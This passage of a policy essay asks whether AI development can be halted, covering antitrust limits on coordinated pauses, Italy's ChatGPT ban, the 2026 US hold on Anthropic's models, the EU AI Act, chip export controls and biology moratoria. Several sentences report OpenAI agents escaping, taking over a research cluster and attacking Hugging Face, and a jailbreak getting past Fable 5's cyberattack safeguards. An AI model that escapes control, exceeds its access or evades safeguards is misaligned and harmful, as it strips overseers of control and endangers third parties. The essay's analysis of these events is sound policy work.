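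Some circumstances fit the charge. In July a group of companies and developers defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which compete with Anthropic's products. Willison noted that Anthropic was not among the signatories. Anthropic said in its own statement that it had never advocated banning such models, but it warned about their misuse and wanted a crackdown on rivals who train models on the output of others' models.

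Whether pacing would protect the leading companies depends on the rule. Compulsory tests and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, so they favour Anthropic unless the law exempts small developers. A limit on how fast the frontier advances favours smaller companies, because it restrains the leaders first and lets others catch up. But the leaders might still gain. Each company spends enormous sums on training partly because the others do, and if they all slowed down together, they could keep selling existing models while spending less on new ones.

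Amodei's November proposals are some evidence against the charge. He opposed using a federal law to stop states from going further, and wanted companies to remain liable for harm even when they had followed the rules. A company mainly seeking protection would usually ask for the opposite on both points. OpenAI also lost time and money in the summer pauses, and marketing would hardly have required it to admit that its own agents could escape.

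A chief executive with shares to sell is a poor judge of when training should restart, even if sincere. That is a good reason to give the decision to someone else, but a weak reason to let training continue, because motives don't determine whether the danger is real.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

If the companies agreed to delay new models, they might break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts treat agreements to limit output as illegal almost automatically. A joint delay looks much like an agreement to limit output. Safety is also a hard defence to make. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court rejected this argument as an attack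 on competition itself.

Fear of prosecution may prevent cooperation that would turn out to be legal. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that this fear could deter companies from running joint safety tests, sharing information and pooling resources, and examines how American policy could allow such cooperation without giving up the main principles of competition law. The *Lawfare* article treats a coordinated pause as the hardest case because it may be the most valuable form of cooperation and is also the most like a cartel.

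The New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter, dated 4 September, from the legislators who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws. They said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe and urged the laboratories to work together on it. The letter is useful political support, but it doesn't protect anyone from federal prosecutors.

The suspicion behind the law is reasonable, because an agreement that gives alignment researchers more time also saves the companies money. A government order would largely avoid the problem, since a company that obeys a legal limit is not conspiring with its rivals. An exemption from Congress for specified safety measures under public supervision would do the same. Both take the decision away from the companies, which is also what Karpf wants.

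### Rivals who continue

If the leading companies slow down while their nearest rival continues at full speed, the delay they can gain before losing their lead equals the lead itself, however gently they slow down. If they are L months ahead and slow to a fraction k of their former speed, the rival catches up after L/(1 − k) months. With a six-month lead and half speed, that takes a year, in which the leaders make six months' worth of progress, so they have gained a six-month delay. At three-quarters speed, it takes two years, in which they make 18 months' worth of progress, and the delay is again six months.

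The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty proposal puts America's lead over the nearest Chinese company at about six months. If that is right, the first two of Amodei's steps can provide at most half of the shorter delay he hopes for, and the rest depends on China. He and Zvi both think America has more room to slow down than its politicians suppose. Restricting chips might slow Chinese companies, and rivals that learn by copying the leaders would slow somewhat when the leaders do. But the leading American companies also have competitors at home. If xAI or Meta is three months behind, Anthropic and OpenAI can delay for only three months before either of them is overtaken.

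OpenAI's two timed stops lasted 25 days in total and covered only part of its work, so it lost little of any such lead. OpenAI also had its own reasons to repair the faults that the stops addressed, since its agents had taken over one of its research clusters. The third premise is therefore true of a short halt that serves the company's own interest. OpenAI decided when each stop began, what it covered and what evidence was good enough to end it, and the evaluators who might have disagreed had no power to keep the machines switched off.

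## Bans, orders and laws that have constrained AI

Governments, unlike invited evaluators, can force a company to stop. They have cut AI research grants, taken AI products off the market and refused to let companies build data centres, usually for reasons that had little to do with superintelligence. These cases still bear on whether people can halt AI, because they show which stages of the work governments can intervene in.

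### Britain stops paying for research

In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded much of Britain's academic AI research, asked Sir James Lighthill to assess the field. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, and he had never worked on AI. His report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, came out in 1973.

Lighthill approved of using computers to automate particular industrial tasks and to model the brain. He was scathing about the work meant to connect the two, mostly on robots and general problem-solving. His main technical complaint was the "combinatorial explosion". If a robot can choose among ten actions at every step, it has 100,000 possible plans of five steps and 10 billion of ten. Programs that could handle a table of toy blocks therefore failed in an ordinary room. He also suggested that men might build robots to compensate for being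 unable to give birth. Like Turing's remark about intellectuals, this is a guess about motives and doesn't address the argument itself.

By the usual account, the Council then withdrew support from AI at all but two or three universities. Edinburgh suffered badly, although its robot Freddy had just learned to assemble a toy car from a heap of parts. Geoffrey Hinton, then a doctoral student there, later had trouble finding funding in Britain and moved to the United States.

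Nobody has measured how much this slowed progress. American funders were also losing patience in the early 1970s, so Lighthill cannot be blamed for the whole slump, and the historian Jon Agar has shown that the Council steered his supposedly independent report from the start. Even so, the report hindered AI research in Britain. Research is the hardest stage to police, but the Council didn't need to police anyone because the researchers depended on its money. Withholding funding would do much less today, when private companies pay for the largest models.

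Lighthill supported cutting funding because he doubted the machines would work. He rejected premise one because results had been disappointing, and his case did not depend on the premise about harm. The money returned ten years later, in 1983, with a £350 million programme called Alvey, largely out of fear of competition from Japan, which had announced an ambitious computing project.

### Italy takes ChatGPT offline

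Fifty years after Lighthill, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against a product that plainly did work. As Laura Liguori and Eugenio Foco explain in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (2023), the Garante found four faults with ChatGPT:

- OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for using the data to train its models.
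- ChatGPT gave out false information about real people.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's own terms excluded children under 13.

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used an emergency power in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to stop OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. In response, OpenAI blocked users there.

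The 11 April order from the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (2023) set out how OpenAI could restore ChatGPT in Italy. It listed nine measures and required seven by 30 April, including a privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check based on the age users declare. OpenAI complied, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after it went offline there.

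Italy's order is unusually useful as evidence because it began suddenly and applied to one country. Economists could therefore compare Italian programmers with their neighbours, using public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of the ban as

(Italy after − Italy before) − (neighbours after − neighbours before).

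Subtracting the neighbours' change removes the influence of anything that affected all the countries at once, but not of anything else that happened only in Italy that week.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 per cent for two business days. This figure counts only releases (finished versions of software that others can download) by developers who had listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day, about 2.4 per cent of these developers published a release, and the ban reduced that share by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their output showed no significant fall.

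A year later, the two economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it. They found no significant effect on output overall, but the share of programmers who resolved a reported problem on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.42 percent. Less experienced users became slightly more productive without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The economists suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes may have slowed beginners down, or that it was a distraction.

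Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied a longer period in *Beyond Code* and got a different result. They compared 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Eight working days | About four months |
| Overall output | No significant change | Down 6.4% without ChatGPT |
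| Beginners | Slightly better without it | Lost the most output without it |
| Other effects | Fewer reported problems resolved | Use of new programming languages down 8.4% |

The longer study is probably the better guide to a ban's effect on developers' output, because software takes weeks to write and a study of a few days may miss most of the loss. But a longer period also gives other differences between the countries more time to distort the result. If the longer study's estimate is right, the average developer lost the equivalent of about one and a quarter working days over the four weeks. Neither study measures the effect of losing AI completely. GitHub's own coding assistant, which also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available, and Italians' searches for VPN services, which can disguise a user's location, jumped after the ban.

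The order slightly but measurably hurt people who used AI, but there is no sign that it slowed anyone who was building it. OpenAI could keep training models in America throughout. The order did improve the product, through changes that OpenAI would not have made voluntarily, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the court decided the case on a single point of jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

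### Washington withdraws a model

In 2026 the American government intervened because it feared that a new model would help people carry out cyberattacks, a fear much closer to the ones in this debate. Days earlier, Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June had barred any compulsory federal licence for new models. It had also asked developers to voluntarily show the government their frontier models up to 30 days before release.

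On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department forbidding it to give any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell American users from foreign ones, so it switched both models off for everybody.

The government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments", since nobody knows how to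 make a model that resists every jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the last point is hard to dispute, because a rule that kept each model off the market until nobody could misuse it would in effect halt releases.

The legal authority was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter relied on export law, under which the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence. The essay raises two main difficulties:

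1. The regulation that the letter cited covers military intelligence users from particular countries, such as Russia and China. The letter covered all foreign nationals.
2. Export law applies when someone *releases* a technology to a foreigner. A person who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer and never sees the model itself. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

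The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions and training on the answers. According to the essay, this is unconvincing because the rules let companies share finished software with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the original code from it. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the restriction a week later.

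Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that no other department had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

The government began lifting the hold on 26 June, when it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and it removed the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 began to return the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) notes that neither side said what Anthropic had changed to get the controls lifted.

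In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request made before a launch. OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said it was cooperating because this was the surest way to a wider release, but that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Commerce Department staff tested the model further, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after the request.

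Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the government had approved Fable 5. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his office had worked to "analyze and approve" it. A week later a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Lutnick's account seems closer to the truth, since Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary route.

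These holds are good evidence that a government can withdraw a frontier model from public use within hours if the developer is based in its country and complies. They don't show that it can stop the research behind the model. Neither company had to stop training, and the hold on Anthropic probably affected research only by locking its foreign staff out of two models. Critics complained that the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up. It may have given them customers, but losing 19 days of sales sets a developer back much less than losing 19 days of research would.

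The holds also applied at the wrong stage to prevent the worst incident of that summer. Two days after GPT-5.6 went on general sale, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI, which had never planned to release the model mainly responsible.

### Limits on data centres

Limits on data centre construction can restrict AI training, but only after a delay. Most places that have tried them were worried about electricity, water, land or noise. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres in August 2025, after residents objected to a large secret project near the wells that supply their water. Several counties in Georgia have also paused applications while rewriting their planning rules. Texas, which has long offered data centres tax breaks, paused approvals in August 2026.

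Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025 alone. The total includes projects that were only delayed, and a company that loses one site can often find another.

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 to save power and land, and began accepting a few again in 2022. Developers went across the strait to Johor in Malaysia, which became one of the fastest-growing data-centre markets in Asia. The pause achieved Singapore's aim of protecting its own electricity supply, but the same result would have been a failure for a government that wanted less AI in the world.

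Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025, partly to give democracy "a chance to catch up" with the technology. His proposal is the only one of these that is mainly about AI, and Congress had not passed it by December 2026. It would be harder to evade than a county's rule because companies would have to leave the country. They could still put better chips into their existing buildings, so computing power would keep growing for a while, though more slowly. A moratorium on buildings is therefore a poor way to stop AI quickly. It might work better to slow growth over five or ten years, if other countries did the same.

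### Europe's power to recall a model

The European Union has the strongest permanent powers over frontier models of any Western government. Its AI Act has placed duties on the developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Developers must test such models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

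The treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prohibit training runs a tenth of that size. In Europe, a company that crosses the threshold must do tests and paperwork, but it can continue. The Act also largely exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission could therefore remove an American model from sale in Europe, but it has no power to stop the training run in California.

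It is too early to measure what these powers have done. Older evidence suggests that European rules delay products more than they delay research. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans in March 2023 and to the European Union in July, after Irish regulators had asked for more information about privacy. In 2024 Meta refused to license its first image-interpreting Llama models to anyone based in the Union. Both cases mainly concerned data protection, so they are only indirect evidence about the AI Act.

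One dispute did affect training. In June 2024 the Irish data protection regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that the pause lasted nearly a year and Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, easier ways to object and filters on what its models produce. But the pause did not stop Meta from developing models, and it released two generations of Llama, trained on other data, in the meantime. The regulator also took X, Musk's social network, to court in August 2024. X agreed not to train its Grok chatbot on the European posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August that year, but in April 2025 the regulator opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok.

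The Act may hurt European developers more, because they can't avoid it by staying out of Europe. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to parts of the Act. Their request is weak evidence of how much harm the Act does, since they have an interest in postponing their own regulation. Mistral also has far less money than its American rivals, which would hold it back under any law.

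### How to build, and whether to

American states have mostly copied the lighter requirements of the European approach. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model when they release it, tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law.

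The Californian and New York laws allow a company to train the largest model in history, provided it documents what it is doing. The White House accord of September 2026 is even less restrictive. Trump and six technology companies agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but no court can enforce the agreement.

Complying with these laws might slow developers slightly. The laws could also make a later halt easier, since a government that wants to stop dangerous training must first know who is doing it and what has gone wrong. But none of them requires a developer to show that a model is safe before building it, which is what FLI's 2025 statement demands.

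California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 by passing SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a large model down completely and forbidden them to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it regulated models by their size and not by how people used them. New York's legislature put a similar ban on release into the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban.

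## Chip export controls: how far a limit on hardware holds AI back

Since October 2022, the US government has tried to make it harder for companies in China to train large AI models by controlling exports of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. No other policy has tried to slow AI development on this scale. The controls are meant to keep America ahead of a rival, not to halt AI development. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the December 2024 rules as aimed at "delaying China's development of advanced AI". No American law stops a company from training a large model in the US, and American companies kept building as fast as they could.

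### Why governments control chips

A training run needs data, methods, engineers and chips. Anyone can copy data and methods over the internet, and engineers can change employers. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and two companies cannot use the same chip at full capacity at the same time.

They also come from very few firms, including the Dutch and Taiwanese companies that the draft treaty relies on. American law reaches chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan because the United States claims authority over certain foreign goods made with American technology. Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

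But a chip is small and expensive, so smuggling pays. Chips can also do their work for somebody on another continent.

### Four years of changing rules

The first US rule, of 7 October 2022, covered chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. In October 2023 the government stopped using connection speed as a test, which brought the H800 under control. It also tightened the limits on chipmaking equipment. In December 2024 it added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

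In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across much of the world. Policy then loosened under the Trump administration, which declined to enforce the rule but did not rescind it until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026).

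In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a close relative of the H100 with more memory, if the US government got 25 per cent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms in January. Officials would no longer presume that they should refuse a licence, and would consider each application if it met certain conditions:

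- The chip falls below set limits on processing power and memory speed.
- Exports of that chip to China do not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and do not delay American orders.
- An independent American laboratory tests samples from every shipment.
- The buyer screens anyone who will use the chips remotely.

In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then the obstacle was largely the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology and issued its own import licences case by case. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites reports that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 were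 in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the quarter ending in October, then announced in November, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping them.

The remaining gap in the controls was that Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Official guidance had left cloud computing outside export law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so a Chinese company could legally use such chips in Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand,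 Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there.

*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) puts the licensing threshold at about 750 H100s, which leaves a lot of computing power unlicensed. At the efficiency the draft treaty assumes, 750 H100s could reach the treaty's upper limit for a single training run in about 16 days, and the scale of GPT-4 in about five months.

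Congress may go further. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which still had to pass. One would block sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. Another would require a way to track exported chips, and the third would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by companies such as ASML.

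### How much computing power China has

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world total was equivalent to more than 15 million H100 chips, which makes China's share about 750,000. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million available in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

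The 5 per cent is an estimate of ownership based on sales data, and it leaves out some chips. It also excludes what Chinese companies rent abroad, so it understates their real position. The controls account for only part of the gap, because American companies were spending far more on data centres and would have pulled ahead to some extent anyway. In 2026 China also turned down chips it could have had. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong were equal to about four-fifths of the processing power Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

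Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, Nvidia's Jensen Huang conceded under oath on 1 December 2026 that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, though he maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

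If the middle estimate is right, smugglers added a good deal to China's supply but left it far below America's. A halt would need to block more smuggling than that, since 140,000 H100s are several times the number needed to train a model on the scale of GPT-4.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models have lagged American ones by much less than one might expect from the shortage of chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It had earlier estimated that open-weight models, the strongest of which are now mostly Chinese, trailed the frontier by about three months. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

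The first of these figures compares countries, but the other two compare ways of publishing a model and are only indirect evidence about China. Epoch AI's figures are based on benchmark scores of released models, so they don't cover what a company has kept for internal use, or how well a model does on work that no benchmark tests. They also don't measure how many customers a company can serve, which is where a shortage of chips may hurt most.

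The lag between Chinese and American developers doesn't measure what the controls achieved, because we can't observe how China would have done without them. Chinese developers were already behind when the controls began in October 2022. They have since caught up partly by learning from American models, which would be possible with or without controls. The best evidence that the controls hurt comes from the people affected. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

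### Why the limit weakens

Better methods let the same chips do more. Suppose that algorithms improve by a factor of g a year, meaning that a developer needs only 1/g as much computation as a year earlier to get the same result. After t years, a fixed stock of chips does the work of g^t times as many. Setting g^t = 10 gives

t = ln 10 / ln g.

The middle column of the table below gives this time for three values of g. The last column instead covers a follower that always has a tenth of the leader's chips. Both know the same methods, and both enlarge their training runs fourfold a year, roughly as fast as the largest runs grew up to 2024. With chips and methods combined, each improves by a factor of 4g a year, so the follower is ln 10 / ln(4g) years behind.

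| g | Time for a fixed stock to do the work of ten times as many chips | Lag of a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 11 months |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 9 months |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 7 months |

A tenfold shortage therefore delays the follower by less than a year. This helps explain how China could own a twentieth of the world's AI computing power and still be only about seven months behind, though nobody outside the companies knows the ratio between their largest training runs.

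The lag stays constant because the follower's stock keeps growing. If that stock were frozen, the follower would fall nearly seven months further behind every year at g = 3. American policy has never frozen China's stock, because it let Nvidia sell weaker chips there and Huawei made its own. Trump suggested in November that China might buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Such sales would keep China behind but let its stock continue to grow.

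Estimates of g vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and MIT found in 2024 that the computation language models needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Their range of five to 14 months puts g between 1.8 and 5.3, so a tenfold gain could take 1.4 to 3.9 years. Dario Amodei guessed 4 in a January 2025 essay defending the export controls. Aaron Scher, first author on the draft treaty, has argued that g might be as high as 60 for developers who are catching up with others' results and can train on the output of existing models.

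A single rate of progress may not fit training runs of every size. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT (2025) used small models to test many of the improvements made between 2012 and 2023. Together with others reported in the literature, these accounted for less than a hundredfold gain, whereas earlier work implied a 22,000-fold gain. Most of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If progress at a small scale is no faster than a hundredfold in eleven years, g is at most about 1.5, and a tenfold gain takes at least five and a half years. A developer with few chips would then gain much less from new methods than the table suggests.

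### Fewer chips, fewer experiments

In the calculation so far, g, the factor by which better methods multiply the work a chip can do each year, does not depend on the number of chips. But researchers find better methods largely by trying them out, which also takes chips. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to research and training, which is about as much as all Chinese companies owned. If a shortage of experiments halved the pace of improvement, so that each halving of the computation needed took twice as long, g would fall from 3 to about 1.7. It would then take 4.2 years before a fixed stock of chips could do the work that ten times as many do now.

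China is a poor place to look for this effect, because DeepSeek can read papers by researchers with plenty of chips and learn from their models. Scarcity also gives engineers a reason to economise, and DeepSeek's engineers put a lot of effort into working around the H800's slow connections. But I doubt that economising can replace experiments for long. Careful programming can save only so much, and the largest gains have come from new designs that somebody had to test at scale.

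### If every country had the same limit

The export controls leak because someone outside China can always supply what China lacks. A worldwide cap on AI chips would close most of these routes, since data centres in Malaysia would be under the same limit as those in China. Smugglers would have to take chips from a declared stock that inspectors were counting. No country would be free to run the large experiments whose results others now copy, so g would probably fall everywhere. The seven-month lag therefore probably understates what a worldwide cap could achieve.

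A country that wanted to cheat on a halt would need its own chip factories, and the export controls may have made a halt harder to enforce. Huang argues against the controls because keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market in which to improve its chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, judged that Chinese-made chips already dominated that market. If China learns to make advanced chips without Dutch machines or Taiwanese factories, a treaty will no longer be able to rely on a few foreign suppliers to limit what China builds.

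A cap would also have to cover the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed by January 2026. Stopping production alone would leave them running, and methods would keep improving. Over ten years, a fixed stock would become about 59,000 times as effective if g stayed at 3, and about 58 times if it fell to 1.5. Nobody knows whether methods can improve for that long, but a cap meant to last decades could not safely assume they will stop. Governments would have to restrict research too, as the draft treaty does, or keep lowering the cap. At g = 3, they would have to switch off nine-tenths of the chips in just over two years to keep the total effect constant, and many of those chips run the AI people already use. Lowering the limit on each training run at the same rate would spare the chips, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller runs.

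## Moratoria in biology: recombinant DNA, edited embryos and mirror bacteria

Biologists have three times tried to hold back their own research because they feared what their experiments might do, whereas chip export controls hold back researchers in another country. Anyone who says that nobody can stop a technology has to explain these three cases, but citing them as a model for AI requires showing that AI is similar enough.

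### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside a bacterium, usually *E. coli*. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including dangerous ones. An experimental gene might therefore escape and spread disease.

In July 1974, *Science* printed a letter from eleven biologists, several of whom had developed the technique. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

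1. Giving bacteria toxins, or resistance to antibiotics, that they did not already have.
2. Joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

The deferral would last until researchers had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. The limits they set were much clearer than the 2023 letter's "more powerful than GPT-4", because a biologist could usually tell whether a planned experiment was on the list.

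Any well-equipped molecular biology laboratory could have broken the moratorium, and nobody was inspecting. Colleagues would have found out mainly when the scientist responsible tried to publish. This was a good deterrent for academics, who need publications and public grants. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", but that can only refer to scientists who worked openly. In the same decade, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme began engineering bacteria, including antibiotic-resistant strains. Western governments learned the programme's size only after one of its directors defected in 1989.

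In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers and journalists. The scientists replaced the full halt, which had lasted seven months, with rules that matched precautions to the estimated risk. Biologists could do the safest experiments on an ordinary bench. Riskier ones required sealed cabinets, special ventilation or weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, and a few remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976.

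Commercial interest put the rules under strain. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and several groups were soon racing to make insulin in bacteria. In 1977, *Science* revealed that a team in San Francisco had used a piece of DNA the NIH had not yet certified. The team had destroyed the results and started again with approved material.

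The feared epidemics never came. In the late 1970s, NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the modified bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules over the following years. James Watson, who had also signed the letter, came to think the alarm had been a mistake. I think he judged it too harshly. Nobody had done the mouse experiment in 1974, and seven months was a small sacrifice for time to work out some precautions.

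### Edited embryos

CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made it much easier to edit human embryos in the 2010s. A faulty edit could harm a child and that child's descendants, and many people feared that rich parents would buy genetic advantages. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to create edited children until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus". Ten years later, FLI set almost the same two conditions for developing superintelligence.

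This restraint held for three years. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui claimed to have edited the genomes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). A third edited child followed. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and had not warned the public. A more discreet doctor might have escaped notice, since the births became known only after a journalist found the trial in a public register and He, who wanted the credit, then announced them himself.

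A Chinese court jailed He Jiankui for three years. In March 2019, specialists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing reminds us of gene therapy's* (2019). Countries would agree not to allow pregnancies with edited embryos "unless certain conditions are met" (BioEdge, *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*). Paul Berg, the lead signatory of the 1974 letter, signed this call too, but other prominent scientists thought a formal moratorium too rigid. No worldwide agreement followed, but no further births had come to light by the end of 2026. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said in 2019 that he wanted to make edited babies, but he doesn't appear to have done so.

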